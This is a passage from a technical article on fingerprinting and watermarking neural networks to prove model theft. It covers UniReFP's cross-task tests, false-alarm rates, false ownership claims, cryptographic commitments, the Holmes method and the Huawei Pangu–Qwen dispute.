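The mismatch is the cross-entropy between the target and the classifier's probabilities. The spread of features is 1 minus the cosine similarity between a picture's features and the group's average, taken over several layers of the backbone. This term matters most after a theft, when only the backbone remains. The third term is the variance of independent classifiers' outputs within the group, and its minus sign favours pictures that those classifiers distinguish from one another. Geng and colleagues used three of these classifiers as reference models and drew one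 at random in each round.

SSL-WM, the encoder watermark described earlier, also makes a backbone produce similar features for different pictures. Its owner does this by changing the encoder, whereas UniReFP changes the pictures after the model is finished.

### One group of three pictures

Suppose a group consists of altered photographs of a street, a beach and a kitchen, and the suspect is a detector built on the stolen backbone. It finds two cats and a boat in the first picture, one of each in the second and a single cat in the third. The owner ignores the position, size and number of the boxes, notes which classes appear and divides by how many there are. With the classes in the order cat, boat, bicycle, the three lists are

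(½, ½, 0), (½, ½, 0), (1, 0, 0)

The similarity of two lists s and t is

1 − JSD(s, t) / ln 2

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of s and t from their midpoint. It is 0 for identical lists and ln 2 for lists with no class in common. The midpoint of the first and third lists is (¾, ¼, 0), which gives JSD = (0.144 + 0.288) / 2 = 0.216 and a similarity of 0.69. The three pairs score 1, 0.69 and 0.69, so the group's score is 0.79.

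The owner then sends the same pictures to an independent segmentation model. Its masks contain a bicycle in the first picture, a boat in the second and both in the third. The pairs score 0, 0.69 and 0.69, an average of 0.46. UniReFP averages the scores of all the groups and flags a model as stolen if the result is at least 0.5. On this group alone, the test would flag the detector but not the independent segmentation model. A segmentation model built on the stolen backbone would also score 0.79 if its masks contained the same classes as the detector's boxes.

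### Eighteen changes of task

Geng and colleagues used three image collections: PET, which mostly shows one animal at a time, and VOC and COCO-Stuff, whose scenes often contain several kinds of object. For each collection, they trained one classifier, one detector and one segmentation model, then turned each into the other two types. They used 50 derived models and 50 independent ones for each of the 18 cases. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen derived model scores higher than a randomly chosen independent one (guessing would give 0.5).

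| Classifier turned into | Dataset | AUC, UniReFP | AUC, TFP-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | PET | 1.000 | 0.770 |
| Detector | VOC | 0.993 | 0.916 |
| Detector | COCO-Stuff | 0.988 | 0.912 |
| Segmentation model | PET | 1.000 | 0.901 |
| Segmentation model | VOC | 1.000 | 0.928 |
| Segmentation model | COCO-Stuff | 1.000 | 0.945 |

No existing fingerprint could run in these tests, so Geng and colleagues made TFP-M as a baseline. It takes its pictures from *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* and scores them with UniReFP's lists of classes. Its fairly high AUCs suggest that much of UniReFP's success comes from converting outputs into lists, which allows pictures designed in 2021 to be used on detectors and segmentation models.

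The AUC was above 0.8 in all 18 cases and at least 0.97 in 13. The weaker results include 0.841 for a VOC detector turned into a segmentation model, and 0.895 on PET and 0.868 on COCO-Stuff for models turned into classifiers. The COCO-Stuff result had a standard deviation of 0.172 over five sets of fingerprints, so an owner's chances of recognising the model depended heavily on which set they generated.

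The paper describes the thief's fine-tuning as light but does not report the number of training passes or the accuracy of the derived models. The results may therefore not apply to a thief who trains until the new model works well.

### Pruning and noise on top of the new task

On COCO-Stuff, Geng and colleagues combined the change of task with other modifications. In some tests, they pruned the model, setting 70% of the backbone's weights to zero before the change or 50% of the whole model's weights after it. In others, they added random noise to the weights after the change. Whenever they pruned or added noise after the change, they then fine-tuned the model further.

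| Change of task | Pruned before | Noise after | Pruned after | Pruned before, noise after | Pruned before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier to segmentation | 0.965 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.952 | 0.961 |
| Detector to classifier | 0.788 | 0.904 | 0.813 | 0.758 | 0.803 |
| Detector to segmentation | 0.939 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.975 |
| Segmentation to classifier | 0.753 | 0.833 | 0.852 | 0.738 | 0.735 |
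| Segmentation to detector | 0.789 | 0.935 | 0.967 | 0.742 | 0.976 |

A classifier turned into a detector and then pruned gave 0.956. Pruning the backbone first usually did the most damage, especially when the new model was a classifier. However, a backbone that has lost 70% of its weights to pruning may no longer be worth stealing.

If the task stays the same, an owner has better options than UniReFP. On modified PET classifiers, UniReFP's AUC was 0.889, against 0.920 for *LiteGuard* and 0.945 for the method in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, both from some of the same researchers. UniReFP also did no better than guessing on most classifiers that had learned only from the stolen model's outputs, with AUCs from 0.445 to 0.559.

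### New classes as well as a new format

In all these experiments the old and new models recognised the same classes. Geng and colleagues do not expect UniReFP to work if the classes change, for example if a thief turns an animal model into one for vehicles. At least one other fingerprint can handle such a change in classifiers, although they know of none. *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* reports tests on 126 classifiers built on seven public backbones, for tasks that included handwritten digits and facial attributes. With the backbones frozen, the method identified the correct backbone for all 126. It became less accurate as more layers were retrained, particularly in networks with batch normalisation.

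UniReFP's score could at least be calculated for a vehicle detector, since it only compares the suspect model's outputs with each other. If the backbone still produced similar features for a group of pictures, the detector might find a truck in all of them. No published experiment has tested this on an animal classifier turned into a vehicle detector.

### How innocent models might score above 0.5

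The AUC measures only how models rank, and Geng and colleagues report no false-alarm rate at their threshold of 0.5. Masks could cause false alarms because the formula assigns every pixel to one of the shared classes, with no exception for background. If background, or a common class such as sky, appeared in all three masks of the earlier example, the independent model's score would rise from 0.46 to 0.71, above the threshold. *ModelDiff* avoids a universal threshold because scores vary between types of model. Instead, it sets the threshold at the highest score among reference models that resemble the protected one but were not derived from it.

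A detector that finds a person in every picture would score 1, whether or not its weights were stolen. Something like this may have happened when Geng and colleagues started from random noise instead of photographs. The AUC for VOC classifiers turned into detectors fell to 0.126, so the independent detector usually outscored the stolen one. *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* also found that classifiers often assign random noise to a single class. A detector that finds nothing returns an empty list, so computing its score means dividing by zero. A thief could cause this deliberately by returning no boxes for any picture that looks odd.

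The reference models are meant to rule out pictures that innocent models also treat alike. For COCO-Stuff classifiers that kept their task, increasing the number of reference models from one to three raised the AUC from 0.827 to 0.896. But all the reference models were classifiers with the owner's classes. An innocent detector might behave differently if it was trained on other data or if it started from the same public weights as the owner's model. Even if none of 50 independent models produced a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence.

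### Was the attack new in 2026?

Geng and colleagues are wrong to claim, in such broad terms, that they are the first to identify the theft of a backbone for a new task as an attack. Adi and colleagues tested a watermark under new heads in 2018, and Li, Wenger and colleagues did so in 2019. *ModelDiff*, which UniReFP does not cite, gives the example of an object detector built on an image classifier. *Protecting Deep Learning Model Copyrights with Adversarial Example-Free Reuse Detection* (2024) uses the term "heterogeneous" for suspects with a different structure or classification task.

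UniReFP's central idea also appeared earlier, in *ModelDiff*. This method makes an altered copy of each of 100 photographs and measures the distance between the suspect model's outputs for the original and the copy. It then compares the 100 distances with those from the owner's model. Each distance is between two outputs of the same model, so the two models can have different classes. The method identified all 12 classifiers that had simply been moved to a new task, including four in which every layer had been retrained. But it was tested only on classifiers, and using it on a detector would require a way to measure the distance between two sets of boxes.

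The planted watermark in ActiveMark, which Chistyakova and Pautov published in October 2025, had also passed a segmentation test. But that test needs the model's embedding rather than its masks, as does the test for their later RandMark. UniReFP's advance is a test that works on the boxes and masks themselves.

### An owner who planted nothing

A fingerprint is useful to an owner who discovers a leak and has no watermark to look for. To make one, the owner needs the original model, some of its training pictures and a few independent models. UniReFP took less than two minutes to generate its 100 pictures for a classifier. The released model does not change, so it loses no accuracy.

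However, a thief can also fingerprint the same model, and *ModelDiff* cannot show which of two related models came first, so the owner also needs dated evidence, such as a registered copy. Fingerprints also cannot identify whose copy leaked if every customer has an identical model, but the owner can make this possible by planting a different secret in each copy.

A dishonest owner can also cheat with fingerprints. Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, altered photographs so that almost any model would classify them correctly and confidently. On a dog-breed dataset, this cut the average *ModelDiff* distance between independent models and the claimant's model from 0.131 to 0.093, below the 0.108 for models actually derived from it. UniReFP looks even easier to abuse, since ten ordinary photographs of dogs would score close to 1 on any good dog detector. Geng and colleagues let the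 owner run the test and do not consider dishonest owners. To rule out this kind of cheating, a judge would have to test the same pictures on independent models.

Shao and colleagues propose that the owner register a target answer beforehand and that the judge compare the suspect model's output with it. UniReFP already has a target list of classes for each group but does not use it in the final test. Adding this check would be a small change, though nobody has measured how often derived models would still match the list.

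Trigger sets, like fingerprints, are open to false claims of ownership. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, made images that independent models misclassified in a chosen way and passed them off as trigger sets or fingerprints. The attack worked against every scheme they tested, including on Amazon's Rekognition image service, even though the accuser had to register the images before the suspect model existed. It does not apply to weight watermarks, which are checked without sending the model any images, but Liu and colleagues consider these too easy to remove. If a weight watermark does survive, an owner who registered a random key in advance can calculate the false-alarm rate, whereas the rate for a fingerprint has to be measured on independent models.

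## What does a positive test on a derived model prove?

Suppose an owner's secret trigger works on a rival's traffic-sign classifier. The owner may want to make three claims about that classifier, and each needs different evidence:

- It carries the watermark. The evidence is a score that independent models almost never reach.
- It descends from the owner's weights. A watermark supports this claim only if it could not have reached the classifier another way. Some watermarks also pass into new networks that someone trains on the marked model's answers, and those networks contain none of the owner's weights. Similar weights are better evidence of descent.
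- The rival had no right to use the weights. No test of a model can show this. The evidence lies in licences, contracts, access logs and records of who received which copy.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) illustrates why a match does not by itself prove an offence. It identifies language models by how often they choose each possible token at a single position. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was at a distance of 0.141 from a Qwen model with public weights. Two measurements of the same model are typically 0.140 apart, so the test could not tell Palmyra X5 from the Qwen model. The paper presents this as a statistical finding and makes no claim about intent. The distance also does not show whether Writer had a licence or some other agreement.

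### False alarms among 10,000 innocent models

A false accusation can lead to mistaken legal claims, compliance work and a damaged reputation. *LiteGuard* therefore recommends treating a match as preliminary evidence from a screening. If a test wrongly flags a share α of innocent models, an owner who screens N of them should expect N × α false accusations:

10,000 × 0.01 = 100

10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01

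Suppose the market also contains ten stolen models and the test catches them all. At a 1% error rate, the owner accuses 110 developers, of whom only 9% are thieves. At one in a million, nearly every accusation is correct. In general,

odds after the test = odds before the test × (share of stolen models flagged / share of innocent models flagged)

The odds before this screening are 1 to 1,000, and a positive result on the 1% test raises them to 1 to 10. If the owner instead tests one rival because a former employee took a copy there, the odds might start at 1 to 1, and the same result would raise them to 100 to 1.

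Testing innocent models alone is an impractical way to establish a false-alarm rate of one in a million. If n innocent models produce no false alarms, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. An owner therefore needs 299 clean results to rule out a rate of 1% and about 3 million to rule out one in a million. For weight watermarks with a random key, the owner can calculate the rate instead. Accepting at most 89 wrong bits out of 256 keeps it below one in a million.

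*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) applies the bound to individual answers. Three language models without the paper's fingerprint each answered 100 mathematics questions, and the detector found the fingerprint in none of the answers. At 95% confidence, each model's false-positive rate per answer could still be as high as 3%. The paper calculates a bound for each model separately, because pooling the answers would assume that all three models have the same rate. It then requires the fingerprint in at least 22 of 100 answers. That threshold leaves a wide safety margin for these three models, but the sample is so small that, by the same formula, up to 63% of all models without the fingerprint could test positive.

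### A threshold for models that have changed task

An owner whose watermark has faded may want to accept a lower score. Adi and colleagues' ImageNet model matched only 24 of 100 trigger labels after its transfer to CIFAR-10, enough to pass a threshold of 20 but not one of 50. Their unmarked ImageNet model matched none, but it had not been transferred and tested with the saved head in the same way.

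Suppose unmarked models score 12 on average after the same treatment, with a standard deviation of 5. A threshold of 20 is then only 1.6 standard deviations above their average. If the scores are normally distributed, about 5.5% of unmarked models would exceed the threshold, so screening 10,000 of them would produce about 550 false accusations.

The control models therefore need to go through the same transfer as the suspect model. The owner takes several unmarked models, retrains the same layers on the same kind of new data for about as long, and then attaches the saved head or runs the same recovery. The owner uses one group of controls to set the threshold and a separate group to check it. Since the owner rarely knows exactly how the thief retrained the model, the controls should cover a range of learning rates and training durations.

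Jiang and colleagues follow part of this design by building classifiers for the same new tasks on unmarked encoders. Used alone, their 5% significance level would produce about 500 false accusations per 10,000 innocent models, but the margin they add to the test should make the real number much smaller. Liu and colleagues recommend that a judge set one threshold for all owners before receiving any claims, so that no owner can adjust it to fit a particular suspect.

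### When both models start from the same public one

Two innocent products can closely resemble each other because their developers fine-tuned the same public model. Let f be the public model's weights, written as one long vector. Training then adds a change to f:

owner's model = f + a

innocent rival's model = f + b

thief's model = f + a + c

Suppose f has length 100, the changes a, b and c each have length 5, and all four vectors are at right angles. The innocent model's cosine similarity to the owner's model is 0.9975, and the thief's is 0.9988. If we first subtract f from every model, the innocent model's similarity drops to 0, while the thief's drops only to 0.71.

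Two developers who fine-tune the same public model on similar data may move its weights in similar directions. The controls should therefore include the public model and other models fine-tuned from it on similar data. A watermark helps if the owner added it after downloading the public model, because an innocent rival's version should not contain it.

A test can be very accurate without settling whether the suspect model came from the owner's. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) tests whether two models began from separate random weights. The method creates altered copies of each model that would be equally likely if the two were independent, then checks whether the originals resemble each other more than the copies do. This gives exact p-values under the paper's assumptions about architecture and training. Among 210 pairs of models, the method found every related pair. But if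 an owner and an innocent rival each fine-tuned the same public model, their models are also related, and the test would correctly flag them.

Tests that rely on outputs have the same difficulty. *TokenPrint* (2026) compared each of five fine-tuned models with 33 possible relatives. The true parent ranked first in only one case and second in the other four, each time behind another model from the same developer. For one 14-billion-parameter model, a sibling built on a different Qwen model scored 0.47 and the true parent scored 0.46.

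A benchmark can miss this weakness if the two models in each of its innocent pairs are too different from each other. All 107 "hard negatives" in *modelDNA* (2026) pair models from different families, so they can show whether a test confuses Llama with Qwen but not whether it confuses two Qwen derivatives.

*Membership is Ownership* (2026) adds a safeguard for image generators. The suspect model must show signs of having memorised the owner's private pictures, and the owner's model must reconstruct those pictures significantly better than any public reference model. If a public model reconstructs them equally well, the owner has no private trait to look for in the suspect model.

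### Holmes and two tests that misjudge fine-tuned models

In *Holmes*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the case where an owner fine-tunes a public vision model on private data. They first tested two earlier methods, using a p-value of 0.01 as the threshold for theft.

MOVE is a kind of watermark. The owner repaints 10% of the training images in a chosen artistic style, keeps their correct labels, and later checks whether the suspect model responds to the style. Zhu and colleagues applied it to a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. MOVE failed to detect both an exact copy (p = 0.55) and a copy that had been fine-tuned further (p = 0.48). When the owner's model was trained from scratch, the p-values were about 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁰. The pretrained model had barely learned the watermark. It classified only 17.5% of the repainted images correctly, compared with 88.2%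 for the model trained from scratch.

Dataset inference tests for traces of the owner's training data. It measures how far an image must change before the suspect model's answer changes, then compares the results for the owner's private images with those for public ones. Zhu and colleagues split CIFAR-10 in half and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on one half and a VGG16, a different type of network, on the other. Dataset inference wrongly identified each as stolen from the other, with p-values of about 10⁻⁴⁸ and 10⁻²⁸. These p-values show only that the suspect model responds differently to the owner's images than to the public ones, which may also be true of a model trained on similar images.

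Holmes tries to separate what the owner's model learned from its particular data from what any similar model would learn:

1. The owner selects the 10% of training images that the model has learned best. A copy of the model then trains for five passes with a trigger and a wrong label on those images. This "poisoned" copy keeps the common features but loses much of what was specific to the selected images.
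2. The owner fine-tunes the public model again, leaving out the best-learned half of the private images. This "benign" model imitates an innocent relative.
3. A small classifier learns to tell two differences apart, namely the owner's outputs minus the poisoned copy's, and the benign model's outputs minus the poisoned copy's.
4. The owner subtracts the poisoned copy's outputs from the suspect's on 100 of the selected images. A statistical test at the 1% level then decides whether the differences look like the owner's.

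In the main tests, the owner's model was a fine-tuned CLIP. Each cell below gives the approximate p-value for CIFAR-10, then for a set of 200 ImageNet classes.

| Suspect | MOVE | Dataset inference | Holmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹⁵, 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁴, 10⁻³⁶ |
| Copy with further fine-tuning | 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁵, 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹, 10⁻¹⁰ |
| New model trained on the owner's labels | 0.17, 0.44 | 0.28, 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁴, 10⁻³² |
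| Innocent model | 0.99, 0.99 | 10⁻⁹, 10⁻⁸ | 0.20, 0.99 |

MOVE did identify direct and fine-tuned copies of CLIP, so its failure on ResNet-18 does not extend to every fine-tuned model. Dataset inference again flagged both innocent models as stolen. Holmes made no mistakes, but it needed both extra models. On CIFAR-10, it flagged the innocent model as stolen without either the benign model (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁰) or the poisoned one (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁵).

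The innocent models in the main tests started from a different public version of CLIP than the owner's model did, so the tests left out the hardest case, in which an innocent rival fine-tunes the same public model on similar data. The table also covers too few innocent models to establish the false-alarm rate. Holmes also flags new models trained on the outputs of the owner's model, so a positive result does not prove that anyone copied the weights.

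Holmes is also hard to use after a change of task, because it subtracts one list of outputs from another and the lists must be the same length. A 17-class traffic-sign model and a 43-class one return lists of different lengths. In the ImageNet test, the thief's further fine-tuning used 200 other classes, so the lengths still matched. Zhu and colleagues do not say whether the outputs then stood for the new classes or the old ones.

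### A dated commitment to the secret key

Without a dated record, an owner could invent a trigger set after seeing the suspect model. The owner would send it 100 abstract images, write down its answers and present them as the planted labels. All 100 would match. A cryptographic commitment prevents this:

1. Before releasing the model, the owner combines the secret key x with a long random string r and computes a short code, c = Com(x, r).
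2. The owner publishes c in a public record with a trustworthy date and keeps x and r secret.
3. In a dispute, the owner gives x and r to the judge, who recomputes the code and compares it with the published one.

Adi and colleagues require the commitment scheme to be hiding, so that a thief cannot learn the triggers from the commitment c, and binding, so that the owner cannot later open c with a different key.

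Liu and colleagues include the owner's identity and the model in the commitment. For tests after a transfer, the commitment should also cover the saved head, the threshold and any recovery procedure, because an owner who chooses these later could search for a combination that passes. The judge should limit how many keys an owner may register for each model. If a random key has a one-in-a-million chance of matching an innocent model, an owner who registers a million keys has about a 63% chance of at least one match.

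Opening the commitment reveals the triggers, and a thief who learns them can block them. Adi and colleagues distinguish private verification, in which the owner must trust the judge to keep the marking key secret, from public verification, in which the owner convinces the verifier through an exchange of messages without handing over the key.

### False claims that a date cannot stop

A commitment proves when an owner chose the triggers, but not that the choice was honest. Liu and colleagues show that a false claim can pass this check without any access to the suspect model. The accuser trains a model on data similar to the suspect's, then alters images until that model and a few independent ones all misclassify them, which makes the suspect likely to misclassify them too.

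They considered three ways to set the threshold: the highest score among innocent models, the lowest score among models derived from the owner's, and the average of both groups. For false claims under Adi and colleagues' scheme, the results were:

| Suspect model | Highest innocent score | Average of both groups | Lowest derived score | Score of the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 10.0% | 29.0% | 48.0% | 94.3% |
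| ImageNet classifier, ten classes | 15.0% | 23.5% | 32.0% | 72.6% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 25.7% | 42.4% | 59.0% | 68.4% |

The false claims succeeded against all six schemes in the study when the threshold was the average, and against five when it was the lowest derived score. Excluding model training, the attack took less than 20 minutes. The accuser's model could be less accurate than the suspect model. On CIFAR-10, an accuser whose model was 75.0% accurate could claim one that was 86.3% accurate.

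Liu and colleagues discuss several defences:

- The judge trains independent models and rejects a trigger set that also flags them. An accuser who can query these models may learn to avoid them, so the judge must limit the number of claims or charge for them.
- The judge chooses the triggers. For a watermark, this means involving the judge before every release, even though most models never lead to a dispute. For a fingerprint, the judge can wait until there is one.
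- The suspect trains its model to resist altered images. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the false claim's score from 94.3% to 32.5%, but that is still above the 29.0% average threshold. It also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1% and can make training 3 to 30 times slower.
- For a watermark built from customers' queries, the customers sign their queries so that the owner cannot alter them. A dishonest customer could still help the owner cheat.

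Shao and colleagues address the same problem for fingerprints with registered target answers. A judge's own controls would still be useful, because they test the evidence directly without relying on the owner to have followed the rules.

### Getting access to the suspect model

The access an owner needs depends on the test and on what the thief's service returns. The table shows the minimum access needed after the thief has replaced the model's head.

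| Test | Access needed | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger set with the original head | Feature vectors | The owner saved the head |
| Trigger set with recovery training | Fine-tuning service | The service accepts the old classes |
| Weight watermark | Weights | The marked layers are still present |
| SSL-WM and similar encoder watermarks | Labels | The owner has suitable pictures or text |
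| ArmSSL | Labels with confidence scores | The service accepts the owner's pictures |
| RandMark | Feature vectors | The final feature layer is still present |
| ActiveMark, SAME and GuardVLA | Weights, or a service that accepts internal values | The layers still fit the owner's key |
| UniReFP | Labels, boxes or masks | The classes are the same |
| Holmes | A score for every class | The lists have the same length |
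| Comparison of weights | Weights | The owner can rule out a shared ancestor |

An owner can run tests that need only the model's output labels as an ordinary customer, without telling the suspect. Access to the weights usually requires the suspect's consent, a contract or a court order. A suspect who licensed the original model may already have agreed to audits. In the United States, Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets one side in a lawsuit request the other side's electronic files for inspection and testing, and the judge can restrict who sees trade secrets. The owner needs a plausible case before making that request, and results from querying the model can help provide one.

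An independent auditor can run the test without showing either side the other's secrets. The suspect supplies the model's weights, and the owner supplies the key and opens the commitment. Because a dishonest suspect could hand over a different model, the auditor first runs the same random inputs through the supplied model and the public service and compares the outputs. The auditor then runs the agreed test on the supplied model and on the controls, and reports only the scores.

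Using two tests in sequence also reduces false alarms. A label test with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 100 of 10,000 innocent models. If the two tests' errors are independent, running a weight test with a false positive rate of one in a million on those 100 would wrongly confirm 0.0001 models on average.

### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts language model, which sends each token through only some of its parallel subnetworks. On 4 July, a group called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub alleging that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Nobody had planted a watermark for this purpose, so the paper relied on a fingerprint as evidence.

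In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) calculated the standard deviation of the weights in four attention matrices in every layer, which gives four curves per model showing how the spread changes with depth. They rescaled each curve to the same average and spread, then measured the correlation between two models' curves for each matrix. The correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Across twelve models, most correlations were between 0.3 and 0.7.

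The method also gave similar curves for models with a known parent. One was a Qwen mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had made by converting ("upcycling") an ordinary model. Yoon and colleagues suggest Huawei did the same. TMTPost (2025) describes further evidence, a notice in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

On 5 July, Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that Pangu Pro MoE came from "incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The lab said it had referenced other open-source code in line with the relevant standards (Yicai, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). The copyright notice is consistent with this, since a developer can reuse the code that runs a model without copying its weights. The Decoder reported that the analysis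 had disappeared from GitHub, although an archived copy was still available.

The correlation of 0.927 is a good reason to investigate. The paper's checks on known descendants show that the method can detect descent, but the paper does not show how often models that were not derived from the original would match this closely. Correlations within the Qwen family were nearly as high, reaching 0.9. Two unrelated models can also correlate because their curves follow a common trend. If each curve has a correlation of 0.8 with depth, and their remaining variation is independent, their correlation with each other is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A stronger study would include many independent models with similar depth, architecture and training.

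Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not work for models with fewer than a billion parameters, but both models in the dispute are much larger. Their paper lists 13 trillion training tokens for Pangu in one place and 15 trillion in another. They also accuse Huawei of fabricating its technical report and suggest that the main contributors probably knew of the misconduct, but a correlation between weights cannot show what anyone knew.

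Both companies published their weights, so outsiders can run more direct tests without a court order. *Independence Tests for Language Models* describes one that matches the models' internal activations and works even when the architectures differ, though its p-values are not exact.

Proof that Pangu was derived from Qwen2.5-14B would not settle whether the use was unauthorised. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets others modify and redistribute the model if they meet conditions such as keeping the required notices. The remaining questions would be whether Huawei met those conditions and whether it had truthfully described how it trained Pangu.
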